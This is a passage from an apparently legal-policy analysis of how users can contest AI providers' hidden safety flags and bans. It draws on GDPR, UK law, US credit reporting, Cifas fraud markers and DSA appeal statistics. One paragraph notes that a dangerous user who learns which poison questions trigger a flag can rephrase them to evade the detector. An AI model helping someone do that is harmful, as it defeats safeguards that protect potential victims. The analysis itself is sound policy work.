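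Occasionally rerouting a user to a weaker model shouldn't qualify as a significant effect under Article 22, but a long exclusion from the best models might. A subscriber who paid for the stronger model loses part of what she bought, and she may not know it. For a security researcher who needs that model to find flaws in a client's software, the effect could be as serious as it was for Mekić. A provider would reply that the user still gets an answer, often a good one, and that no one is entitled to the newest model. If a long exclusion does qualify, OpenAI's rule that staff can't override a failed Daybreak verification would be hard to reconcile with Article 22.

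Teen mode arguably has a significant effect on an adult, because it limits what information he may receive, lasts indefinitely if he does nothing, and can be lifted only if he provides a selfie or an ID. The effect can look minor, since he can usually leave within minutes by verifying his age and can still use the assistant for most purposes. The argument that it is significant is strong for a locksmith whose account isn't eligible for verification, but weak for one who prefers not to verify. For users who really are under 18, the provider could reply that the restrictions protect them, although the preamble also warns against making significant automated decisions about children.

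A ban that cancels a paid subscription probably has a legal effect, because it ends a contract. The guidelines give cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, so the user wouldn't need to show a similarly significant effect. A provider has a better argument that banning a week-old free account has neither effect, since the person has lost little and can go elsewhere. That argument weakens if the account held years of work or if the ban extends to every future account.

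One refusal to answer the novelist's question about heart tablets is probably not significant, but months of guarded answers about her father's illness could affect her choices. The note's secrecy helps her argument, because she wouldn't know to look elsewhere. But the effect would be hard to prove, because she would have to show how the assistant would have answered without the note.

Even if Article 22 applies, a provider can make an automated decision when it is necessary for a contract with the user, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the user explicitly consents. A provider would probably argue that it couldn't run a safe service for millions of people if humans had to make every decision. That argument is persuasive for a temporary check on one request, but less so for a permanent ban, because bans are rarer and a person could review each one first.

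When a provider relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22 gives the user the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These rights would cover most of what the novelist needs. But they depend on a finding that the decision's effect is significant, so users may have the weakest protection against the least visible flags.

### What have regulators decided?

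Regulators appear to have given little direct guidance on assistants' memories or on banning users from chatbots. The best-known complaints about accuracy concern false information about a person that a model gives to others. The privacy group noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and in 2025 on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having killed his children.

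Both complaints test whether the duty of accuracy covers model-generated text, which also matters for safety notes written by a model. They don't settle how a user can contest a suspicion stored in her account. Any user in the EU can take that question to her national regulator without paying for a lawyer. Under the debt-discharge cases, a court can fully review the regulator's decision on her complaint.

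### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Articles 12 and 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording alongside edits by the member states' negotiators. The Commission's version of Article 12 would have let a company refuse an access request from someone who used the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would have needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the request was excessive.

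This could have hurt a banned user who wanted her file to prepare an appeal. Workers would have faced the same problem. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their employment rights, and the European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights, according to Turki's summary on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. A decision could have counted as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A provider defending an automated ban would no longer have had to explain why a person couldn't make the decision.

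The member states soon abandoned the change to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in March in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the first compromise had removed it. The presidency's June list of GDPR amendments, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), contained none to Article 22.

The same note rejected a lower burden of proof for refusing requests, because it would affect people's rights and conflict with recent case law. The EU's data protection authorities had also recommended keeping the existing burden. A later June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still required companies to demonstrate an abusive intention. But its examples of abuse included using a right to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A provider might cite that phrase against a banned user preparing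 a lawsuit, although seeking evidence for a case is different from obstructing one.

The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two institutions must still negotiate a final text, so Articles 12 and 22 apply unchanged for now. White does not mention any revival of the Article 22 change in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

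White reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to exclude information from the definition when the company holding it couldn't identify the person. That change would have strengthened OpenAI's argument that the chemistry student's hashed code isn't personal data.

Another part of the Council's position could weaken users' objections. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes a new article that would generally make it lawful to use personal data in the context of AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The article refers to the existing right to object, but noyb doesn't consider this a real safeguard because the right would apply anyway. Rudl describes the change more narrowly, as permission to train AI on personal data when a company has a legitimate interest. If noyb's broader reading is right, a provider could use the new article to defend safety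 notes as well as training, and a user who objected would have a weaker case.

### Britain after the 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now generally automate significant decisions without relying on a contract, a law or explicit consent. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health data, so an automated restriction based on a note about self-harm would be harder to justify than one based on cybersecurity requests.

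In return, a company must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The duty to inform helps users who don't suspect a decision and so wouldn't make an access request. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which is close to the Dutch court's approach to Uber. But the safeguards apply only to decisions with a significant effect, and ministers can make regulations about which effects qualify.

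The Act also creates *recognized legitimate interests*, including preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A company that relies on one doesn't have to weigh its interests against the user's, which would make the novelist's note easier to defend. But the company can't then use the data to make a significant decision solely by automated means, so a provider that relied on a recognized interest for a ban would need meaningful human involvement in the decision.

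The right of access is somewhat narrower in Britain than in the EU. The Act confirms that a company has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search for a person's data. British law already allowed any controller to withhold data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. British courts still give weight to *Nowak* because it predates Brexit. The *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* rulings came later, so judges may consider them but don't have to follow them.

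Since June 2026, British law has also required companies to provide a way, such as an online form, to complain about how they use personal data. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, look into it without undue delay and tell the person the outcome. People can complain without having been banned or significantly affected, so a British user could complain about a safety note that the provider's appeal process doesn't cover. The company can still reject the complaint, and the user would need to know or suspect that the note existed.

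## What does credit reporting show about correcting a file?

Under data protection law, a flagged user usually has to suspect that the flag exists before she can do anything about it. American credit law instead requires a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report to tell them so, and to explain how to get the file and dispute it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, sets the rules for credit reporting in the US. *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, describes the industry. Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on about 200 million people. Roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other *furnishers* supply the data, and the bureaus sell reports to businesses such as banks, landlords and car dealers.

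### How a person corrects a credit file

A company that refuses someone credit or a job because of a report must send them an *adverse action notice*, according to FTC testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. The notice tells them that they can get a free copy of the report from the bureau and dispute any mistakes.

The person then has to ask for the file, read it and spot the error. The bureau must disclose everything in the file on request. People can also get a free report from each national bureau every year without waiting for a refusal.

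Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a person can dispute an item as incomplete or inaccurate. They have to identify the item and explain what is wrong with it, but they don't have to prove the error. The bureau can stop investigating if it reasonably considers the dispute frivolous or if the person hasn't provided enough information. It then has five business days to tell the person why it stopped and what information it needs.

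When someone disputes information in their file, the bureau must normally investigate free of charge within 30 days. It can take up to 15 more days if the person sends relevant new information during that time. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must notify the furnisher, the company that supplied the information, and pass on all the relevant information the person provided. The furnisher must also investigate.

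If the item turns out to be inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify, the bureau must delete or modify it. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, because an item they can't support has to come off the file even if the person can't disprove it. By contrast, the crime novelist's safety note stays unless she can persuade someone that it is wrong.

The bureau must send the result within five business days of finishing its investigation, with a revised report if anything changed. On request, it must describe how it checked the item. It can put a deleted item back only if the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and it must then notify the person within five business days. It must also maintain procedures to keep deleted items from reappearing by accident.

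After a credit bureau deletes an item, the person can name businesses that already have a copy of the report and ask the bureau to tell them about the deletion. The bureau must then notify those that received the report within the past six months, or two years for employers. Without a request, it doesn't have to notify them. An assistant provider could do this more easily, since it would mostly be sending the notices to its own systems.

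A person who loses the dispute can add a short statement to the file. The bureau can limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the person write it. Later reports must show that the item is in dispute, but the bureau may replace the person's words with a code or summary. A lender can read the statement and still refuse the loan.

Credit bureaus must remove most negative items from a person's reports after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten, even if the person never asks. Congress set these limits, so US bureaus can't extend them through an industry code, as SCHUFA tried to do in Germany.

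The Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's rule that generally suspends the use of disputed data, a gap that would matter to the novelist. A lender can rely on the disputed item throughout the investigation.

### How often the files are wrong

In its 2012 accuracy study, the FTC had 1,001 randomly selected people review their reports from all three bureaus. A study associate helped each of them look for errors. The FTC encouraged them to dispute any mistake that could affect their credit score, then compared their old reports with new ones.

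| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

The table supports two different readings. The industry's trade association emphasized the small number of serious effects in *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, published on PR Newswire. Consumer groups could point out that one person in five had something to correct. Both are accurate for the sample, but 5% of 200 million people is about 10 million who might have been offered worse loans because of an error.

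Nearly four in five of the FTC's participants who found an apparent error got at least one report changed. Anthropic upheld 10.6% of appeals in its latest figures, but the two groups aren't comparable. The FTC's participants had seen their files and had help choosing what to dispute, whereas a banned user often has to guess what the evidence is. Some items may also have been deleted because a furnisher couldn't verify them, which doesn't prove they were false.

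The study also shows that the number of disputes is a poor guide to the number of errors. According to the same industry statement, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), another federal regulator, found in 2012 that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers disputed anything in their reports. When the FTC had people review their files, 26% found a potentially important error. The gap would probably be wider for safety notes, since users can't see them at all.

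A year later, the FTC's contractor tried to reach 179 participants who still had unresolved disputes and interviewed 121 of them. Thirty-seven now accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still believed something in their file was wrong, but half of them planned to give up. The most common reason for giving up was that the item wasn't important or they weren't interested in pursuing it, and some said they didn't have the time. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that a user who stops appealing agrees with the decision.

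Deleted items rarely reappeared. The contractor drew new reports for 202 people whose files had been corrected, and an old negative item had returned in only two cases. Congress had tightened the rules on reinsertion in 1996 after years of problems. The result suggests that a firm rule against reinsertion could also help with assistants' notes, although a returning debt is easier to recognize than a suspicion restated in different words.

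### When the investigator asks the accuser

The weakest part of the dispute process is the investigation. In its 2012 white paper, the CFPB reported that the bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to the furnishers instead of resolving them internally. They used a shared system that described each dispute with standard codes. At the time, it couldn't carry the documents people had sent in, such as a letter confirming that they had paid a debt. The industry later added that capability.

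A dispute code such as "not mine" gives a furnisher little reason to doubt its records. If the furnisher looks up the account, finds the same name and confirms the debt, the bureau can record the item as verified, even though the furnisher may only have repeated its original mistake.

People who lost a dispute often didn't learn why. In the FTC's follow-up interviews, 49 of the 121 said they had received no notice that the item would stay. Another 56 remembered a notice, but 29 of those said it gave no explanation. They were recalling events from about a year earlier, so the true figures may be better. Even so, the Act's detailed rules on notice didn't ensure that people understood the outcome.

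### Complaints and enforcement since 2024

Complaints about credit reporting have risen sharply since these studies. The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints across all products in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), up from about 3.2 million in 2024. Roughly 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88%, were about credit or consumer reporting, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

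It is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from errors. The CFPB blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for abuse of its complaint portal (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). Some of these firms try to raise a client's score by disputing accurate information. The agency describes the system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims" (quoted in WTOP, 2026, *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB*). Consumer groups disagree. In an October 2026 letter to Congress, they call the bureaus' dispute process broken and opaque (National Consumers League, 2026, *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation*).

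AI has made it harder to tell honest complaints from mass-produced ones. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the CFPB is concerned that the bureaus' software, which rejects batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences, may also reject letters that people asked ChatGPT to write. An honest person who needs help with a letter could then look like a client of a credit repair firm. AI providers will have the same difficulty with appeals against flags, and similar wording alone would be a poor reason to reject an appeal.

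The CFPB changed its complaint portal in June 2026, partly to remind people to use the bureaus' dispute process before complaining to the agency, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. In a statement published by Americans for Financial Reform, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center objects that the law creating the CFPB doesn't require people to go to the bureaus first. In September, ProPublica (2026) reported that the agency would stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words, which will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the complaints are genuine.

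Enforcement hasn't grown with the complaints. Goodwin's *Credit reporting* counts four public enforcement actions in 2025 over credit reporting, monitoring or repair, while the CFPB dismissed six such matters after the change of administration. The agency has also proposed cutting its complaint staff by 40% from its level at the start of 2025. Detailed rights protect people less when few officials enforce them, so those whose disputes fail may have to go to court.

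### Sergio Ramirez and the terrorist list

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) limits who can do that. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife had agreed on a price for a car at a Nissan dealership when the dealer ran a credit check. TransUnion's report on Ramirez carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list. A salesman told him that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car. His wife bought it in her own name.

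The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the list, which names terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom Americans generally may not do business. TransUnion had sold alerts about it as an extra since 2002, but its software compared only first and last names, not birth dates. According to the appeals court's account, reproduced in an appendix filed by TransUnion (2020), the report printed the birth dates of the two listed men it had matched to Ramirez.

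Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The copy he received didn't mention the alert. A separate letter then told him that he was a potential match but didn't explain how to dispute this. He consulted a lawyer and canceled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

Sandra Cortez had already sued TransUnion in 2005 because it had matched her to someone born 27 years later. The jury found against TransUnion and wrote on the verdict form that the company should completely revamp its practices. TransUnion then began requiring names to match exactly and changed "match" to "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

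Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who received similar letters in the first seven months of 2011. The jury awarded each of them more than $7,300, over $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million, and the Supreme Court then reversed the judgment by five votes to four.

The majority's objection was about *standing*, the rule that a person needs a real stake in a dispute to sue in federal court. It was not a defense of the alerts. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm, such as lost money, an injury or something close to a harm that courts have traditionally recognized, and that a defendant's violation of the law isn't enough by itself.

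TransUnion had sent businesses the reports of 1,853 people, including Ramirez, during those seven months. These people could sue over the company's careless procedures because their harm resembled defamation. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was literally true, but the Court held that being labeled a "potential terrorist" does much the same harm as being labeled a terrorist. The novelist could use that reasoning against a provider that defended its note by pointing to the word "possible".

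The other 6,332 people had the same alert in their files, but they hadn't shown that TransUnion sent it to anyone. Kavanaugh compared the alerts to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion might have sent the alerts at any time. He answered that a risk that never comes true doesn't normally justify damages, just as a driver can't sue someone who swerved dangerously behind her but never hit her. A person can ask a court to prevent an imminent and substantial harm, but these plaintiffs wanted money. They also hadn't shown that they knew about the alerts.

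Justice Thomas, dissenting, noted that nearly a quarter of the group had alerts sent to potential creditors within seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough. He also argued that Congress had given each person a right to careful procedures, so violating that right was itself an injury. Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

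### What the ruling means for a flag inside one company

At first, the novelist seems to be in the same position as the 6,332, because her provider doesn't share the note with anyone. If Congress gave users a right to accurate safety notes, a provider would argue that a note it never sends is like an unsent letter in a drawer.

But her assistant reads the note, which changes the answers she gets, whereas the 6,332 people couldn't show that anyone had acted on their alerts. If she pays for the assistant and the note makes it worse, she could claim to have lost money. As with a GDPR claim, though, the note's effect would be hard to prove, and the provider holds the evidence. Unless the provider records when a note affects a reply, neither side may be able to tell whether hers did.

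She would have more trouble claiming that the note damaged her reputation. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that many American courts haven't treated disclosures inside a company as publication. Even when the writer gives a document to someone else, a plaintiff generally needs evidence that someone read it rather than merely processed it. That evidence would be hard to provide for a note that only software handles.

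A legislature that wants to protect flagged users therefore shouldn't rely only on private claims for damages in federal court. It could let a regulator act without waiting for an injured user, or let users ask for an order to correct the note. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, so state law is another possibility.

### Britain's fraud markers

Britain has a system closer to a safety flag. Cifas is a fraud prevention organization with over 775 members, including banks and lenders. Members record suspected fraud in a shared database, which they search before accepting a customer. They recorded more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026. A marker in the database can stop someone from opening a bank account or getting a mortgage, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*.

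Cifas sets a standard of proof for these markers. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* requires:

- reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime;
- clear, relevant and rigorous evidence;
- conduct that fits one of the database's defined case types;
- a decision by the member to reject, withdraw or end a product because of the fraud, with limited exceptions.

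The standard of proof for a fraud marker is lower than in a criminal court. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3619227*, a ruling on a complaint against Halifax, notes that a marker doesn't require proof of fraud or a conviction. But the Service's *DRN 4132816* explains that suspicion alone isn't enough. The firm has to support the marker, including by showing why it thinks the customer took part in the fraud and wasn't an innocent party.

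The novelist's note would fail this test because general questions about poisons aren't clear and rigorous evidence that she attempted a crime. A provider could fairly reply that a marker visible to hundreds of companies should require stronger evidence than a note that makes one assistant more careful. That argument is weaker for a permanent ban, or for OpenAI's block on a safety identifier, since OpenAI's staff can't lift the block.

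Cifas members must also be able to retrieve the evidence behind a case. Anthropic may be unable to do this if it keeps a safety score after deleting the conversation the score came from.

Cifas markers usually last up to six years. *A guide to Cifas marker removal* (2022), by the law firm Setfords, gives shorter periods for people who need protection, with 13 months for victims of impersonation and two years for people who register themselves as at risk. Cifas requires members to distinguish innocent parties clearly from suspects. AI providers could make the same distinction when a hacker takes over a user's account, so that the hacker's requests don't count against the user.

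Notice is the weak point in Britain too. Cifas members must tell customers in advance how they may use their data, but Setfords says a lender doesn't have to tell a person when it files a marker. Many people find out only when another company turns them down. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5623832*, a customer, Mrs A, complained that she couldn't offer evidence against a marker because she didn't know the reasons for it. The investigator thought Halifax hadn't needed to give her the reasons when it applied the marker, and suggested she ask Cifas.

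A person who wants to challenge a Cifas marker starts with the company that filed it. Cifas' *Disputing information held about you* says members can take up to eight weeks to reply, although the Financial Ombudsman Service's guidance gives financial firms 15 working days for a final response, or 35 days if they need longer. If the company rejects the complaint, Cifas reviews the case and aims to finish within a month. A customer of a financial firm can then go to the ombudsman. The law firm Gherson's *Challenging a CIFAS marker* says they must do so within six months of the financial firm's final decision.

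The ombudsman is the most useful part of this system for AI providers to copy. It is independent of the bank and can ask for call recordings, account statements and login records that the customer may never have seen. It can also tell the bank to fix the problem and pay compensation. The customer doesn't need to know how the bank detects fraud, as long as someone outside the bank can examine the evidence. The drawback is that a person may wait three months before the ombudsman receives the case.

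### Where the comparison with credit fails

A credit bureau can check a disputed item with the furnisher, the company that supplied it. An assistant provider writes, stores and acts on its own flags, so if it had to verify a flag with the source, it would be checking with its own classifier. This makes an independent reviewer more important than in credit reporting. But corrections are simpler in principle, because a single company controls every copy.

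Credit files mostly record events that a document can confirm, such as whether someone paid a bill. The novelist's words are just as easy to verify, but her intent isn't. If providers had to delete everything they couldn't verify, they would lose nearly all notes about what a user may be planning, including the accurate ones. A workable rule would have to depend on whether the evidence reasonably supports the suspicion and how much harm the restriction does.

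Adverse action notices are also hard to adapt to AI assistants. A lender can send one letter about one loan decision, but an assistant may consult a note hundreds of times a month, and each answer may be only slightly more guarded as a result. Users would soon ignore a notice attached to every affected answer, so a provider would do better to notify the user when it creates the note or when the restriction becomes serious.

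Disclosure also carries different risks in the two systems. People who learn that late payments lower their credit score can start paying on time, which is what lenders want, but a dangerous user who learns which questions about poisons trigger a flag can rephrase them to avoid detection. Credit repair firms do manipulate credit reporting, but mostly by attacking the dispute process. The risk of evasion supports keeping the detector's workings secret, though the British ombudsman's role shows that a user can still have someone independent check the evidence.

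### When sharing a flag could bring the Act into play

The Fair Credit Reporting Act probably doesn't cover the novelist's note while it stays with her provider. The Act regulates *consumer reports*, which are communications from a *consumer reporting agency* about matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation. A communication counts only if someone uses it, or expects to use it, to decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions. A consumer reporting agency is an organization that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others, either for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative.

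A direct warning from one AI company to another would probably fall outside the Act too. The definition excludes a report that contains only a company's own transactions or experiences with the person. If OpenAI told Anthropic that it had banned someone for fraud, it would be describing its own experience.

A shared blacklist would be different. If several AI companies set up an American version of Cifas to pool their flags and check new customers against them, the organization running it would be assembling other companies' information for third parties, much as ChexSystems does for US banks checking applicants' past accounts. It could still argue that access to a chatbot isn't the kind of eligibility the Act covers, but that argument would be much harder to make if it sold the flags to employers, insurers or lenders.

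If the Act did apply, a company that rejected the novelist because of the database would have to tell her. She could see her file and dispute the note, and the database's operator would have to delete the note if nobody could verify it. She would have more rights against a flag that hundreds of companies could see than against one kept by a single company. That difference is reasonable given that a shared flag could harm her at many companies, but it leaves her with almost no rights under American credit law against the flag she actually has, which only one company holds.

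## What do social media appeals show?

The EU's Digital Services Act fits the crime novelist's situation better than credit law does, because it deals with companies that write and enforce rules for their own users. Its rules on giving reasons and handling appeals have applied to nearly all sizable online platforms since February 2024. Lawmakers designed these rules for services that host users' posts, and whether they also bind AI assistants is a separate question. But the rules have produced far more evidence about notice and appeal than any AI company has published.

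### The appeal system in the Digital Services Act

Article 17 requires a service to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their posts, cuts off their payments, or suspends their account or part of the service. The user must receive it no later than the day the restriction starts. Under the final text (Council of the European Union, 2022), the statement must cover the restriction, its duration where relevant, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule applied and why the content breaks it, and the ways to appeal. It must also be precise enough for the user to make use of those appeals, so a bare reference to "cyber abuse" would probably be insufficient. The duty doesn't extend to deceptive bulk advertising.

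Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, which can include information showing that the user's conduct doesn't warrant the measure. The novelist would need that ground, because she did type the words and her defense is her reason for typing them. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them solely by automated means.

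Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified body independent of both sides. The body normally has 90 days to decide. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless she manifestly acted in bad faith. The platform must engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling. The user can still go to court.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and to stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must send a warning before taking either measure, and the measure can last only for a reasonable period. They must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the person posted or filed, how serious they were and, where possible, the person's intention. The share matters for heavy users because a simple count would treat someone with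 three violations in 10,000 posts the same as someone with three in ten.

These safeguards against hasty suspension apply only to illegal content. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. Articles 17, 20 and 21 cover those decisions too.

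### How often platforms reverse themselves

In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30%. Anthropic's latest reversal rate for appealed bans was about a third as high.

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (Maynard) compiles the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed 39.1% of them, at least in part. The rate varied widely by platform. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6%, and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search recorded 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

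A SHEIN seller who loses a listing over a missing document may get it back by supplying the document, so the appeal results don't show that SHEIN's moderators are almost always wrong. Approval rates also depend on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of Tumblr users' appeals in the same six months, or 47% if the 10% of appeals that were duplicates are excluded.

### Rulings on the merits and rulings by default

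Appeals Centre Europe is an Article 21 body in Dublin that hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, published in May 2026, covers 10,285 decisions in the year to March. Users won 7,378 by default. Reviewers saw the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59%. Including the defaults would raise the rate to 88%, but that number mainly measures how often platforms failed to send anything.

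Some published figures don't separate default rulings from other decisions. When the Centre's first report came out, Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* put the share of overturned decisions at over three-quarters of 1,500, including cases in which the platform hadn't provided the content. Maynard's figure for all outside bodies, 85.5% against the platforms in late 2025, doesn't separate them either.

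The 59% also combines opposite mistakes. Most of the content the reviewers saw had stayed online after someone reported it, and in those cases a ruling against the platform meant it had been too lenient.

| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
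| Platform removed the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended the account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The last row is the closest to a user-level flag, but it has the least evidence. We can't safely apply the 35% to the thousands of suspensions that nobody could review, because the platforms supplied the files and may have found it easiest to supply those with obvious violations.

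Newer figures are higher overall. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says the Centre received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review. The Centre had started to take scam cases, and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the nearly 5,000 cases reviewed were about scams that platforms had left up. Without those 1,000, the rate would still be about 71%, so scams account for only a small part of the rise. Because the new rate covers every type of dispute, it is no better than the old one as a guide to wrongful flags.

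### Missing evidence and private chats

Some platforms said they couldn't find material about suspended accounts, although the user had provided the details they asked for. Some sent the short biography from the user's profile, which didn't help. Others didn't send the material, arguing that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content, a position the Centre rejects.

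When the evidence did arrive, the process worked. A Romanian user had lost a TikTok account over alleged hate speech. The Centre read the post, found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike against the account, which TikTok did. In a Dutch case, the post praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the Centre agreed with the suspension.

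Cooperation has improved unevenly. Meta has begun to share somewhat more information about suspensions. MyJoyOnline reported in May that YouTube said it was committed to working with outside bodies and had agreed to share disputed content. But in the year to September, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 items. Of those it needed from Google because they were no longer public, it received two.

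A flag built from private chats would be harder to review than any of these. If a platform leaves a post up and ignores the Centre's request, the reviewers can follow the link and read the post, but a private chat has no public link. The Centre also asks for the last post that led to a suspension, whereas a flag based on several weeks of scores may have no single decisive message. A reviewer would need the whole series of scores, the note a model wrote about it, and enough of the surrounding conversation to see what the user was doing. For example, three questions about poison look worse on their own than among forty about a story's plot and dialogue.

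The novelist has one advantage over a suspended Instagram user because the conversations are her own. If she can still export them, she can give them to a reviewer and consent to their use, though she can't include a safety note that her provider won't show her.

A default ruling wouldn't solve her problem. An American credit bureau must delete an item it can't verify, but a platform that ignores the Centre can lose the case and still leave the suspension in place. Even rulings on the merits often have no visible effect. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions about content left online, and the Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

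### What explanations change

The best-known evidence on explanations comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators and their bots remove posts and sometimes give a reason. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed 32 million posts. Explanations were associated with lower odds that moderators would remove the user's later posts, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

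The study was observational, so nobody assigned the explanations at random. Moderators may have explained removals more often to newcomers who seemed willing to learn and who might have improved anyway. A drop in removals would also be harder to interpret for an AI assistant. Reddit moderators want users to learn to write acceptable posts, but a would-be poisoner who learns to write an acceptable question may still intend to poison someone.

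Explanations also affect how people feel about a decision. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Those who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again, but many had neither read the guidelines nor received an explanation. Of all respondents, 37% didn't understand why their post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate.

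Later research extended these findings to people who see others being moderated. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts to compare users who had seen an explanation of why someone else's post was removed with similar users who hadn't. Those who had seen an explanation later posted more. Other users don't see notices about private flags, so an AI provider would have to publish anonymized examples to get a similar benefit.

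*Who, Why, and How* analyzes the largest of the newer datasets, which covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. It found that users complied more and self-censored less after moderation by bots than after moderation by humans, which suggests that explanations needn't take much staff time. Bots may do well partly because they get the easy cases. A user can quickly add a missing tag to a title, but no equally simple change would clear up a suspicion of violent intent. An automated message could still tell a user that a flag exists and which rule it concerns, leaving staff time for the appeal.

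### Appeals that don't seem fairer

The evidence that appeals improve perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence for explanations. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran an online experiment on automated moderation decisions. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal and asked participants how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt they had. No form of appeal improved these ratings. In their written appeals, participants disputed the particular decision but also objected to automation, the system's inconsistency and content moderation itself.

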